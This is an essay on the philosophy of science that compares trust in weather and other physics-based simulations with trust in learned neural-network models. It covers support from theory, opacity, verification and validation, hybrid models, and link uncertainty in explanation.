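# From simulations to learned models: which grounds for trust carry over

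## How simulations earned trust, and what a learned model is

A computer simulation is a program that steps a mathematical model of a system forward in time, usually by approximating equations from an established theory. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists ran the first ones just after the Second World War, and people now use them in climate science, astrophysics, engineering, epidemiology, economics and many other fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) surveys the philosophical work on them. Much of that work is about what entitles engineers, governments and forecasters to act on the results of a large simulation when no person can follow all its steps.

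A learned model can do similar work to a simulation. Its developers choose a flexible mathematical form, today usually a neural network, and fit its parameters to data instead of deriving them from theory. Learned models now forecast the weather alongside simulations, using the same kind of starting information and producing the same kind of output. Forecasting is therefore a good place to examine whether people's reasons for trusting simulations also apply to learned models.

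### A weather simulation, step by step

The physical equations that govern the atmosphere cover Newton's second law for moving air, the conservation of mass and energy, the gas law that relates pressure to temperature and density, and the evaporation and condensation of water. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the real atmosphere, so forecasters divide the air into a three-dimensional grid of cells and store a few numbers for each, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. They set the starting values by combining a recent forecast with measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations.

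The program then advances all these numbers by a short time step, and repeats. The transport of heat by wind is one small ingredient, and it shows how the method works. In one dimension, with a steady wind of speed $u$, the temperature $T$ obeys

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = -u\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}.$$

A simple program replaces the two rates of change with differences between stored numbers:

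$$T_i^{\text{new}} = T_i - \frac{u\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\,(T_i - T_{i-1}).$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the width of a cell, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and cell $i-1$ lies just upwind of cell $i$. With cells 10 km wide, a wind of 10 metres per second and a step of 300 seconds, the fraction is 0.3. A cell at 15 °C whose upwind neighbour is at 12 °C therefore cools to 14.1 °C. If the boundary between the warm and cold air was sharp, in the exact solution it moves 3 km and stays sharp, whereas the program smears it over a whole cell. Smaller cells reduce the smearing but take more computing time. If the step is so long that the wind crosses more than one cell, this scheme becomes unstable and the errors grow until the results are meaningless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the program only approximates the solution to the original equations. Somebody has to judge whether the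 approximation is acceptable.

The grid cannot represent some processes because they are too small. A cumulus cloud may be a kilometre across in a grid of 10 km cells, but such clouds carry a great deal of heat and water upwards. Modellers therefore use a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the clouds' heating and rain from the average conditions in the cell. Theory constrains these formulas only loosely, and modellers may choose a coefficient for reasons other than physics or mathematics, for instance because the whole simulation behaves better with it.

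### A learned weather model, step by step

Learned weather models such as AIFS and FourCastNet often take in and give out the same gridded fields of temperature, wind and pressure as a physics-based model, as Higgs (2026) notes on a University of Reading blog. The two kinds of model differ in how they get from one field to the next. Developers train a learned model of this kind on a long record of past atmospheric states, rather than encoding the laws of physics in it directly. That record already combines observations with the output of earlier simulations.

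Training works roughly as follows. Let $x_k$ be the recorded state of the atmosphere at one moment and $x_{k+1}$ the state six hours later. The network is a function $f_w$ with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as $w$. The developers define a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the record:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert f_w(x_k) - x_{k+1} \rVert^2.$$

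Developers start from random weights, compute how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this many thousands of times. In working systems, the loss counts some variables more heavily than others. To make a forecast, developers feed in today's state, take the output as the state six hours from now, and feed that back in, reaching ten days after forty passes. According to Higgs, such forecasts take less time to compute than traditional ones, at comparable accuracy.

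A modeller can point to the place in a simulation where gravity enters, or to the coefficient that sets how fast a cloud mixes with the air around it. A single weight in a trained network has no physical meaning of its own, because its effect depends on all the other weights. Higgs therefore asks whether the network's internal logic is physically sensible or "merely statistically convenient", and whether the network will handle unseen cases or has learned shortcuts that happened to work in the record it was trained on.

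Developers' first answer to the second worry is a held-out test, which uses data they kept back from training. For weather they typically keep back whole years, because consecutive days are so alike that holding out random days would leave near-copies of the test cases in the training set. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorise, but it supports trust in new cases only so far as they resemble the test cases. They may not resemble them if there is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases it is used on. A heatwave hotter than any on record could cause this, as could a slow change of climate. Simulations are also vulnerable, because modellers tuned their parameterisations to past conditions. But mass is still conserved in a record heatwave, so a simulation with conservation of mass built in keeps that ground for trust.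 Developers of a trained network have to find out whether the regularities in it also persist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts simulations, which scientists mostly use where they can assume established principles and causal connections, with machine learning, which they often use where such connections are unknown or absent. Forecasting is unusual in this respect because the principles governing the atmosphere are known, yet the learned model does not state them. The two kinds of program also overlap, since some climate scientists put neural networks inside simulations as parameterisations of clouds. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh has examined this practice and is sceptical about its reliability.

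### Winsberg's problem

For most of the twentieth century, philosophers of science asked how evidence supports a theory. They tended to treat applying a supported theory as deduction, which needs no further defence. Winsberg (1999), in *Sanctioning Models*, objected that this leaves out the work that simulation involves. When nobody can solve a theory's equations exactly, scientists need a complex chain of inferences to get from the theory to a claim about, say, a particular storm, and even an excellent theory can give a worthless result. Winsberg called deciding which results to believe "sanctioning", and argued that it has its own epistemology.

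He described knowledge from simulations as downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because scientists start from an accepted theory and work towards the particular case, so some of the theory's credibility carries over to the result. It is motley because the result also depends on parameterisations, numerical methods, coding tricks, hardware limits and sometimes assumptions that contradict the theory. (In one standard example, artificial viscosity, modellers treat a fluid as far stickier than it is to keep the calculation stable.) It is autonomous because comparison with observation cannot be the only reason to accept the result, since scientists often simulate precisely because data are sparse.

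These descriptions fit some simulations better than others. A climate projection for 2100 is autonomous, but tomorrow's weather forecast hardly is, since we can check it against tomorrow's measurements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Parker has complained that the scheme relies too heavily on physics. Social scientists run simulations with no governing equations. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation (1971), squares of two colours on a board follow a simple rule about how many neighbours of their own colour they prefer, and even mild preferences produce a sharply divided board. There is no established quantitative theory from which this model could derive credibility. So neural networks are not the first models to lack governing equations, although anybody can read Schelling's rule.

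A learned weather model mostly lacks downward support from theory, or gets it only indirectly, through training data that simulations helped to produce. It is still motley, because developers choose the form of the network, the loss and the training schedule largely by trial. Autonomy fits less well, because a learned model needs plentiful data to exist at all, yet people will want to use it, as they use simulations, for cases that the data do not cover.

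Neither theory nor observation could supply all the trust that simulations earned. In later work, Winsberg accounts for that trust partly by drawing on Ian Hacking's studies of experiment. People come to trust laboratory instruments and procedures through long successful use, and continue to trust them even when theories change. Winsberg argues that the same is true of simulation techniques. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly cautions that use alone does not make a technique trustworthy, because someone must also have found that it worked.

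### Opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definitions that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, everything in the process that bears epistemically on its result. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know all of that. Ordinary opacity is common, and study can often remove it, as when a student reads a program for the first time. No amount of study removes essential opacity. A person who checked one arithmetical operation every second would need more than thirty thousand years to check a trillion, and a large simulation performs many more than that. In a big experimental collaboration, someone usually understands each part, but Humphreys holds that for most simulations no group of people could in practice reproduce or understand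 the computation.

Julian Newman has objected that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that developers can find and correct their errors in a well-built modular program. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reply that good engineering creates opacity of its own, since programmers deliberately hide lower-level detail from anyone working at a higher level. Newman seems right that good engineering makes a program easier to repair, but it doesn't enable anyone to follow the trillion operations in a run. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects instead that the definition is too narrow to capture what people mean when they call simulations opaque.

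Simulations and neural networks are both essentially opaque, so essential opacity alone does not distinguish them. A weather modeller who cannot follow a simulation's run can still read its equations and form an expectation of what should happen when, for example, the sea surface warms. A network's developer can read every weight and still form no such expectation, which suggests that networks are also opaque in a way that the definition of essential opacity does not cover.

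### Verification and validation

Engineers and climate scientists usually divide the checking of simulations into verification and validation. Verification is checking that the program solves the chosen equations correctly, including both the code and the accuracy of the numerical solution. Validation is checking that the model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose, chiefly by comparing output with observation. Coveney and Highfield (2020), in *When We Can Trust Computers (and When We Can't)*, repeat the engineers' mnemonic that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Verification is the mathematical part and validation the empirical one. One sentence of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry swaps these two labels, though its definitions are correct. The term "validation" can also mislead in machine learning,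 where a "validation set" is data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. A good score on that data is weaker evidence than a good score on a held-out test.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system in the sense that the words suggest. Concluding that a model is right because its predictions match the observations is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. This is a real danger in the earth sciences, because a quite different model may match the same observations. Natural systems are also never closed, so influences that the modeller left out can always intrude. Agreement with observation therefore confirms a model only partially, though more agreement confirms it more. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that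 the main value of such models is heuristic. That conclusion looks too strong for weather forecasts, which people check daily and use for much more than suggesting ideas. Their logical point counts against taking "validated" to mean "true", but not against validation in the modest sense of good enough for a purpose.

Winsberg objected, in work after 1999, that scientists cannot cleanly separate the two activities. Modellers usually choose a simulation's equations as a compromise between what describes the phenomenon best and what a computer can handle, and sometimes choose them to cancel an error that the grid introduces. They also usually have only weak direct evidence that the numerical solution is accurate. They therefore test the equations and solution method together against known facts, and adjust whichever part seems to help.

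Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, thought that none of this was new to philosophy. People can ask of any model whether it represents its target, even one solved with pencil and paper. Once someone has decided how close a computed answer must be to the exact one, whether it is close enough is a mathematical question.

They also defended keeping the two questions apart even where modellers do not separate them in practice. If a simulation fails, its builders need to know whether to repair the equations or the calculation. A successful simulation may also contain two errors that cancel each other in one application but may not in the next. But Frigg and Reiss conceded that simulation does give modellers a new problem here. It is a form of the Duhem problem: when a scientist can test several assumptions only in combination, a failed test does not show which of them is wrong.

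Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, proposes a practical remedy from particle physics. Specialists first verify the small component models, for instance by comparing the computed field of a simple magnet with an exact solution. Others then assemble the components into a simulated accelerator and compare its behaviour with measurements, without altering the verified parts. He also recommends simulating the same target with two or more different models. Separating these steps seems workable where the components obey well-understood laws and exact solutions exist for simple cases. A weather modeller would probably find it harder to keep them strictly separate, because the formula for clouds has no exact solution to check against and modellers adjust it according to how the whole simulation performs.

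A learned model is at the far end of this scale. Its developers can check that the training code does what they meant it to do, but the network contains no equations of the atmosphere to verify its output against. Trust in the model therefore depends almost entirely on tests of it as a whole.

Durán and Formanek, who hold that a reliable process can justify belief in its output even when nobody can survey the process, list four sources of reliability for simulations: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A finer division, with room for what people can learn from a model's equations or from its internal parts, yields eight grounds on which someone might trust a simulation or a learned model:

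- derivation from a theory that has evidence of its own;
- checks that the program carries out the intended computation;
- a stated margin of error, with some reason to believe the statement;
- comparison of its predictions with observation;
- agreement with other models that rest on different assumptions;
- past success, so far as new cases resemble old ones;
- inspection of the model's internal workings;
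- the competence and standing of the people and institutions that build and check it.

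## Support from theory: equations, parameters and training data

Physicists have tested the laws of motion and heat in laboratories, wind tunnels and engines, and almost none of that evidence comes from weather forecasts. If a simulation works out what those laws imply for the atmosphere, some of the trust in the laws should extend to its results, even for conditions that nobody has observed. The argument has three premises:

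1. Evidence from outside the simulation supports the equations and gives reason to expect them to hold in untried conditions.
2. In those conditions, the equations rule out most of what might otherwise happen.
3. The program computes a close enough approximation to what the equations imply.

It follows that a result for untried conditions deserves some trust before anyone can compare it with observations.

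Philosophers disagree about how easily trust in a theory carries over to a program based on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms hold that a program's output inherits justification from mathematical principles, numerical methods and the expertise of its builders. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that nobody trusts a person's calculations just because the rules of mathematics are sound. They think we need evidence that the person calculates well, and that a program needs its own evidence too.

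Their reply shows that the premise about the program needs separate support, but the theory still matters. Suppose two pupils have answered every multiplication question correctly so far, one by following the rule for multiplying and the other by memorising a table. We have better reason to trust the first with larger numbers.

### Parameters that someone can measure

Equations from theory often contain quantities that people can measure separately. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, use the standard model of an epidemic as their example. It divides a population of $N$ people into those still susceptible ($S$), those infected ($I$) and those who have recovered or died ($R$):

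$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. If people stay infectious for five days on average, $\gamma$ is 0.2 per day. Doctors can measure $\gamma$ by following patients, without looking at the curve of total cases. Suppose a modeller fits the equations to such a curve and the best fit has $\gamma = 2$ per day, so that people are infectious for half a day on average. The doctors can reject that value however good the fit is.

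The same parameters let the modeller reason about an untried policy. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, each early case infects 2.5 others. Halving people's contacts should halve $\beta$, so each case would infect 1.25 others. The prediction may be wrong, for instance if people cut only their least risky contacts, but an epidemiologist can see which assumption to question.

Nobody can check a network's weights in this way. A common type of unit in a neural network adds a constant to the sum of its weighted inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a developer doubles the constant and all the weights coming into such a unit, and halves all the weights going out, the network still computes the same function. Measurements of the atmosphere therefore cannot show that a weight should be 0.4 rather than 0.8, and a meteorologist cannot rule out either value as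 unrealistic.

Neuroscience may be an exception. Ezequiel López-Rubio proposes that a network's weights can represent the strengths of connections between real neurons, an idea Buijsman and Durán (2024) discuss in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. He concedes that artificial neurons are much simpler than biological ones and that the usual training method is unrealistic for a brain. The individual weights in weather networks have no comparable interpretation.

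Many simulation parameters, such as the coefficients that modellers tune in their cloud formulas, have no more support from theory than a learned model's weights. Only some parameters therefore have this advantage over weights, and a simulation may depend heavily on others.

### Simulations that depart from the equations

The argument from theory would be simplest if programs followed the equations as closely as computers allow. Some of the most useful programs do not. Artificial viscosity is the clearest case. A shock wave, such as the one in front of a supersonic aircraft, is far thinner than any practical grid cell. A simple program that tries to represent this sudden jump produces false ripples, which can ruin the calculation. Modellers therefore add an extra pressure wherever the fluid is being squeezed:

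$$q = c^2 \rho\,(\Delta x)^2 \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^2 \quad \text{where } \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} < 0, \quad \text{and } q = 0 \text{ elsewhere.}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $u$ its velocity, $\Delta x$ the width of a cell and $c$ a number that modellers choose by trial. The extra pressure $q$ spreads the shock over a few cells so the grid can represent it. Since $q$ depends on cell width, it cannot be a property of air, and nobody regards it as even roughly true of air. But modellers put the same term into the equations for momentum and energy, so the totals of both are still conserved. The speed of the shock and the change in pressure across it come out about right, although the simulated interior of the shock is wrong.

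Damping of this kind also blurs detail in the simulation. One modeller recalled for an American Meteorological Society meeting that, before better methods arrived in the 1960s, he and his colleagues mostly applied heavy viscous damping and "watched everything turn to mush".

The better methods came from Akio Arakawa, a meteorologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. He solved a problem that had appeared in 1956, when Norman Phillips ran the first simulation of the general circulation of the atmosphere that produced something like real weather maps. Spencer Weart writes in the American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device* that the flow began to look strange after about twenty simulated days, and that by thirty days the numbers had reached values never seen on Earth. The grid caused the problem, though Phillips first suspected rounding errors.

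Suppose grid points are 300 km apart. The equations multiply one field by another, and multiplying two waves that are each 800 km long produces a wave 400 km long. At points 300 km apart, a 400 km wave takes the same values as a 1,200 km wave, so the program treats it as the longer one. This error recurs at every step and can add energy to motions that should not have it, until the computed values grow without limit.

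Arakawa (1966), in *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion*, worked with a simplified flow that is two-dimensional and cannot be compressed. Its vorticity $\zeta$, the local spin of the fluid, obeys

$$\frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial t} = J(\zeta,\psi) = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial x}\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial y} - \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial y}\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial x},$$

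where $\psi$ is a function from which the wind at every point follows. In a closed region, this equation keeps both the average kinetic energy and the average squared vorticity constant. The usual way of writing $J$ on a grid preserves neither. Arakawa considered four grid versions of $J$ with the same order of accuracy, and showed that a weighted average of them preserves both quantities only if three of them count equally and the fourth not at all:

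$$J_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(J_1 + J_2 + J_3).$$

With this version, whatever energy or squared vorticity one grid point gains from another, the other loses, so neither total can grow without limit.

The advantage of Arakawa's scheme is that long runs stay stable. It is no more accurate than the usual scheme at moving a simple wave across the grid. In his own analysis, its leading error in every direction equals the usual scheme's worst value, which is twice the usual scheme's error for waves that run diagonally.

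Some of Arakawa's colleagues objected that the real atmosphere does not conserve squared vorticity, so a program should not enforce this. According to Weart, Arakawa replied that the constraint was only a device to make the calculation behave more realistically. It worked very well, and many other groups adopted it. James Hansen's group at NASA used it in a climate model whose cells were up to 1,000 km wide, with barely a dozen covering the contiguous United States. The model still produced a jet stream, although the real one is often much narrower than a single cell.

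Philosophers often cite the Arakawa operator as a case in which modellers changed the equations to cancel an error introduced by the grid (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to Johannes Lenhard's discussion), but Arakawa's paper supports a more mixed reading. The scheme's two constraints follow from the equation for two-dimensional flow, and the usual grid version loses them, so in that respect his scheme is closer to the theory. It departs from the real atmosphere, where friction and vertical motion change the two quantities that the scheme holds constant. Arakawa took the constraints from theory, but modellers kept them in simulations of the real atmosphere because the runs were stable and looked right.

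Theory alone therefore never justified trust in the results, even for simulations. Artificial viscosity and Arakawa's scheme both conserve certain totals, and theory supports the results in that respect. In other respects, modellers needed evidence that the departures from theory did no harm.

### Are learned models free of theory?

A learned model has no governing equations to depart from, but theory might support it in other ways. Termine and colleagues address this by comparing learned models with phenomenological models, which describe measurements without proposing a structure that would explain them. For example, a physicist with data on cosmic ray showers might adjust a convenient mathematical curve until it fits. Such models start from measurements and predict without explaining, and theory does not dictate their mathematical form. Termine and colleagues find the same features in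 learned models.

They call a step in building a model theory-indifferent if people can carry it out without knowing anything about the scientific field. Their main example is fitting the weights, because developers can minimise the same loss by the same method whether the data concern cancer or finance. Developers also usually choose the type of network by the format of the data, so they use similar networks to tell cats from dogs and moles from melanomas.

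Termine and colleagues imagine a network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. A developer could retrain it to detect arthritis in similar scans of knees without learning any medicine. By contrast, an economist who wants to use the epidemic model for the spread of financial risk must first argue that risk spreads between firms much as infection spreads between people. Developers also rely less on theory to choose variables. Older programs for detecting psychiatric disorders used measures such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, because neuroscientists knew it was relevant. Newer networks construct their own variables from the raw image.

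Most philosophers who have written on the subject, including Mel Andrews, argue that machine learning needs theory. Jens Ulrik Hansen and Paula Quinon find theory in how people generate data, formulate the problem, evaluate the algorithm and even design the network. Sabina Leonelli has documented how curators of biological databases sort their data by terms for the phenomena that biologists study. Developers of weather models give their networks temperature, wind, pressure and humidity because meteorologists know that these quantities largely determine what the atmosphere does next.

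Termine and colleagues agree that scientists need theory to use a learned model, and that theory gets into the model through the data, which they call "theory-infection". But they do not count preparing the data as part of building the model, because the people who prepare the data are usually not the people who build the model, and one data set can serve many models. They also complain that Andrews moves between saying that learned models necessarily depend on theory and saying that they should.

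Much of this dispute is about where building a model begins, which matters little for trust. If theory supports the data, it gives some support to a model fitted to them, whoever prepared them. Termine and colleagues make a more important qualification in a footnote. They claim that developers can build excellent models without theory, but by "excellent" they mean accurate on new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The argument from theory was meant to justify trust in predictions outside that distribution. They leave open whether theory is needed there, and note that some researchers think it would make learned models more robust.

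A model designed with the help of theory may still leave out the theory that matters most. Termine and colleagues describe AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an exception because its developers drew heavily on knowledge of proteins. But Buijsman and Durán quote the structural biologists Anastassis Perrakis and Titia Sixma, who note that AlphaFold does not represent the energies that make a protein fold in nature. It can accurately predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, although the chain would never take this shape without its partner chains or the iron-bearing haem group. Buijsman and Durán also cite a simpler explanation for AlphaFold's success. The library of known structures for single protein domains is nearly complete, so few new cases differ much from the training data.

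### Physics at second hand

Most of the theory in learned weather models comes from their training data. Stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in the record of past weather. Meteorologists fill these gaps with a reanalysis, running one modern forecasting system over decades of old observations. As in everyday forecasting, the system corrects each short forecast towards the latest measurements and starts the next forecast from the result.

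The correction weighs the forecast against the measurement according to how reliable each is. Suppose the forecast temperature at some place is 12 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there gives 14 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average is

$$T = \frac{12/1^2 + 14/2^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = 12.4\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

A real system estimates millions of values together and uses physical relationships to spread each correction, so a pressure reading also changes the estimated wind nearby. Where no observation is close enough to have an effect, the system records the forecast unchanged.

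A network trained on a reanalysis is thus trained partly on the output of a physics-based simulation. Outside the tropics, for example, large-scale winds blow nearly along lines of equal pressure, and any network that matches the record well must roughly reproduce that pattern. Controlled experiments can test whether it has also learned the law behind the pattern. The network may also reproduce the simulation's faults, including errors in its formulas for clouds and rain, and other networks trained on the same record may share them. Theory gives good reason to believe the training examples, but much weaker reason to believe what the network computes for a state unlike any of them.

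Researchers sometimes train a network on simulation output alone, without observations. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to compute an ice sheet's speed from its thickness and its friction with the ground. The training data came from a simulation that used simplified equations for ice flow, because the fuller equations take much more computing. A network that fit these data perfectly would therefore reproduce the simplification.

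As with the physical model, a glaciologist can judge whether the friction value used in this design is plausible, because friction is an input with a physical meaning. This is one advantage of the physical model that the design keeps. To apply such a network to a particular glacier, modellers leave its weights unchanged and adjust the friction until the computed speeds match measured ones.

### Hybrid models

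Developers can also put theory into the learned model itself. One method, the physics-informed neural network, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda L_{\text{physics}}.$$

The second term measures how far the network's output violates a known equation, and the number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Jakeman and colleagues mention networks trained in this way without any data. Theory guides the training, but the network may still violate the equation, especially in conditions that the training did not include.

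Other developers build a conservation law into the structure of the network. Suppose the network predicts how much water moves between neighbouring cells, and the program subtracts that amount from one cell and adds it to the next. If the network predicts 3 units when the true figure is 1, the forecast for both cells is wrong, but the total amount of water is right. The total is right for any weights and any weather, so theory fully supports it, but only the training data support the predicted movement. Arakawa's scheme matches gains and losses in the same way, but calculates the amounts from an approximation to the equations.

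In another kind of hybrid, a neural network replaces one of a simulation's parameterisations. Stephan Rasp and colleagues (2018) trained a network to supply the effects of clouds, using output from a more detailed and much slower physical model. Buijsman and Durán report that the network was highly accurate on the test data but could not handle a sea-surface warming of more than 4 °C, which took temperatures above those in its training data. This is a serious failure in a climate model because its users want to know about a warmer world.

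Rasp and colleagues blamed overfitting, meaning the network had fitted accidental details of its training data. Suzanne Kawamleh thinks the more basic cause is that the network does not represent convection, the process by which warm, moist air rises and forms clouds. A formula that represents the process, even crudely, limits what the model can do in new conditions and gives modellers something to check. She found no network that had generalised on this task as of 2021.

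Basic physics partly supports Kawamleh's argument. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so about 30% more after four degrees. A conventional formula can include that relationship and apply it at any temperature, whereas a network has to learn it from data that stop at some temperature. But developers could try to address this without doing all that Kawamleh asks. They could give the network relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, which should change much less as the climate warms. This would use theory to choose the inputs without representing convection at all. If that were enough, her claim that nothing can replace the representation of processes would be too strong.

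NeuralGCM, published in 2024 by researchers at Google and partner institutions, combines the two approaches more closely. A conventional program solves the equations for the large-scale movement of air, and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes that the program leaves out. The developers trained the two together against a reanalysis. Theory supports the large-scale equations, though solving them on a grid raises the usual doubts. The network's contribution is harder to interpret, because training adjusts the network to make the combined forecast fit, which can include cancelling errors in the conventional part. The developers reported that NeuralGCM could track several decades of past climate when they supplied the sea temperatures, but that it did not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

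## Whether an opaque model can explain: link uncertainty

A forecaster who runs NeuralGCM mainly needs to know whether to believe its output. A climate scientist may also hope to learn from it why clouds behave as they do, but believable output does not guarantee an explanation. A farmer can have excellent reasons to believe a frost forecast without knowing why frost forms. Conversely, social scientists learned from Schelling's model of segregation how a city might divide along racial lines, but nobody would use it to predict who will live on a particular street.

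Durán and Formanek's appeal to reliable processes concerns belief rather than understanding. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can use an opaque network to understand a phenomenon, and that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her argument also matters for belief, because people who know why a model's predictions are right can better judge when they will stop being right.

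### What people need to know about a model

Sullivan begins with implementation black boxes, which are hidden details of a program that make no difference to whether a model can explain something. For example, a program can compute 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by keeping a running product, or by first breaking the problem down and then multiplying back up. If a climate model uses the result, a scientist can use the model to explain a climate pattern without knowing which method the program uses.

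Schelling's model has such details too. In the version Sullivan describes, an agent moves to the closest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. With eight neighbours, it stays if three are of its own kind and moves if only two are. People can run the model on a computer or with coins on a chequerboard. Either way, they don't have to follow any particular agent's moves to learn that such a mild preference separates the two kinds.

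But at this point they have learned only that mild preferences could produce segregation, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. To explain why a real city is segregated, they also need evidence that its residents' preferences drive their moves. The geographer William Clark supplied limited evidence of this about twenty years after Schelling published the model. If he had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not explain any actual city, however well people understood its rule.

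Sullivan's case for neural networks then has three premises:

1. People can understand segregation through Schelling's model without knowing how somebody implemented it.
2. Developers know in general how a neural network works, and what they do not know is also implementation detail.
3. Equally opaque networks differ in how much they help people understand, and the differences follow the evidence for the link.

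She accepts that understanding would be very limited if people knew only a model's inputs and outputs. But a network's developers also know its structure and training method, which they choose, and they can use indirect tools to estimate which parts of an image most affect the output.

### Three equally opaque networks

Andre Esteva and colleagues (2017) trained a network to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Sullivan considers its link uncertainty low because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, and they rely partly on appearance when deciding on biopsies. The network can therefore help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The developers trained it mostly on white skin, so it is unreliable on other skin, but Sullivan thinks the network still provides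 some understanding, though narrower in scope.

Deep Patient, a network from Mount Sinai hospital in New York, has a weaker link. Its developers trained it on the medical records of about 700,000 people and tested how well it predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It was more accurate than competing models, but did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests in patients' records is a poor guide to their risk. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She thinks that it shows disease can be predicted from records, and that it suggests correlations to examine in clinical trials or long-term studies, but that it does not yet explain why anyone falls ill.

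Her third case is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) used to classify people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, the network correctly identified the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth gives rise to sexual orientation and also affects the shape of the face.

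Evidence linking the network's success to hormones is missing. Wang and Kosinski themselves noted that many of the features the network used came from grooming and from how people pose for dating profiles. The sample included only white Americans who were open about their orientation. Sullivan adds that existing research counts against the hormone theory, or against the idea that faces reveal such traits. The network's high score was evidence that photographs on these websites contain clues to orientation, but not that hormones caused them.

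These comparisons make a good case that outside evidence matters, but a weaker case that opacity doesn't. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart point out that even if a model needs a link to its target, knowledge of the model may still be necessary. All three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them cannot show how much more people would understand if they could see how one of them worked.

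### Is the rest only implementation?

Räz and Beisbart mainly attack the second premise. Whoever uses a program for factorials knows exactly which function it should compute, because a one-line definition fixes the answer for every whole number. No such definition exists for recognising handwritten digits. Even if every pixel is either black or white, an image of 28 by 28 pixels can take $2^{784}$ forms, or about $10^{236}$. The standard collection contains 70,000 labelled images. For nearly all other possible images, nobody has written down the right answer or has a short description of what a trained network will do.

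A reader of Schelling's short rule can work out roughly what should happen if agents become more tolerant. Developers who know how they trained a network still cannot reason this way about the function it learned. Räz and Beisbart also doubt that the indirect tools make this possible, since they mostly deal with one image at a time. They conclude that Sullivan is right if "understanding" means having some grasp of a subject, but wrong if it means being able to explain why something happens.

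Their objection seems right about what remains hidden. In the factorial program, nobody knows how the computer calculates a known function, whereas in a network the function itself is largely unknown. But that doesn't mean people need to know the whole function. A dermatologist could explain a diagnosis without understanding millions of the network's weights, provided she knew that the network had relied on the irregular border of the mole.

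*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) summarises Florian Boge's distinction between two kinds of opacity. People may not know how a network learns, and they may not know what it has learned. Boge thinks that simulations have no counterpart to the second kind, because their builders put the content in themselves.

Doboszewski and Elder illustrate the point with research in cosmology. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on galaxies from simulated universes. A network could use the properties of a single galaxy to estimate how much matter the galaxy's universe contained, to within about 10%. But networks trained on galaxies from one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. The networks had evidently learned something specific to each set that nobody could easily identify.

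Boge had earlier taken a milder view in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, written with Grünke. The paper compares simulations and networks in particle physics, where scientists use both on the same data. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists simulate how two protons collide, how the fragments decay and form new particles, and how these particles affect the detector. They then train networks on the simulated collisions to pick out the few real collisions that might contain a new particle.

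Boge and Grünke trace the simulation's opacity to its complexity and the network's to the method of learning. Physicists can reduce the simulation's by studying how its component models fit together, but for networks they need to study the learning process. Boge and Grünke thought researchers could partly overcome both kinds of opacity, and that both resemble kinds found in science without computers.

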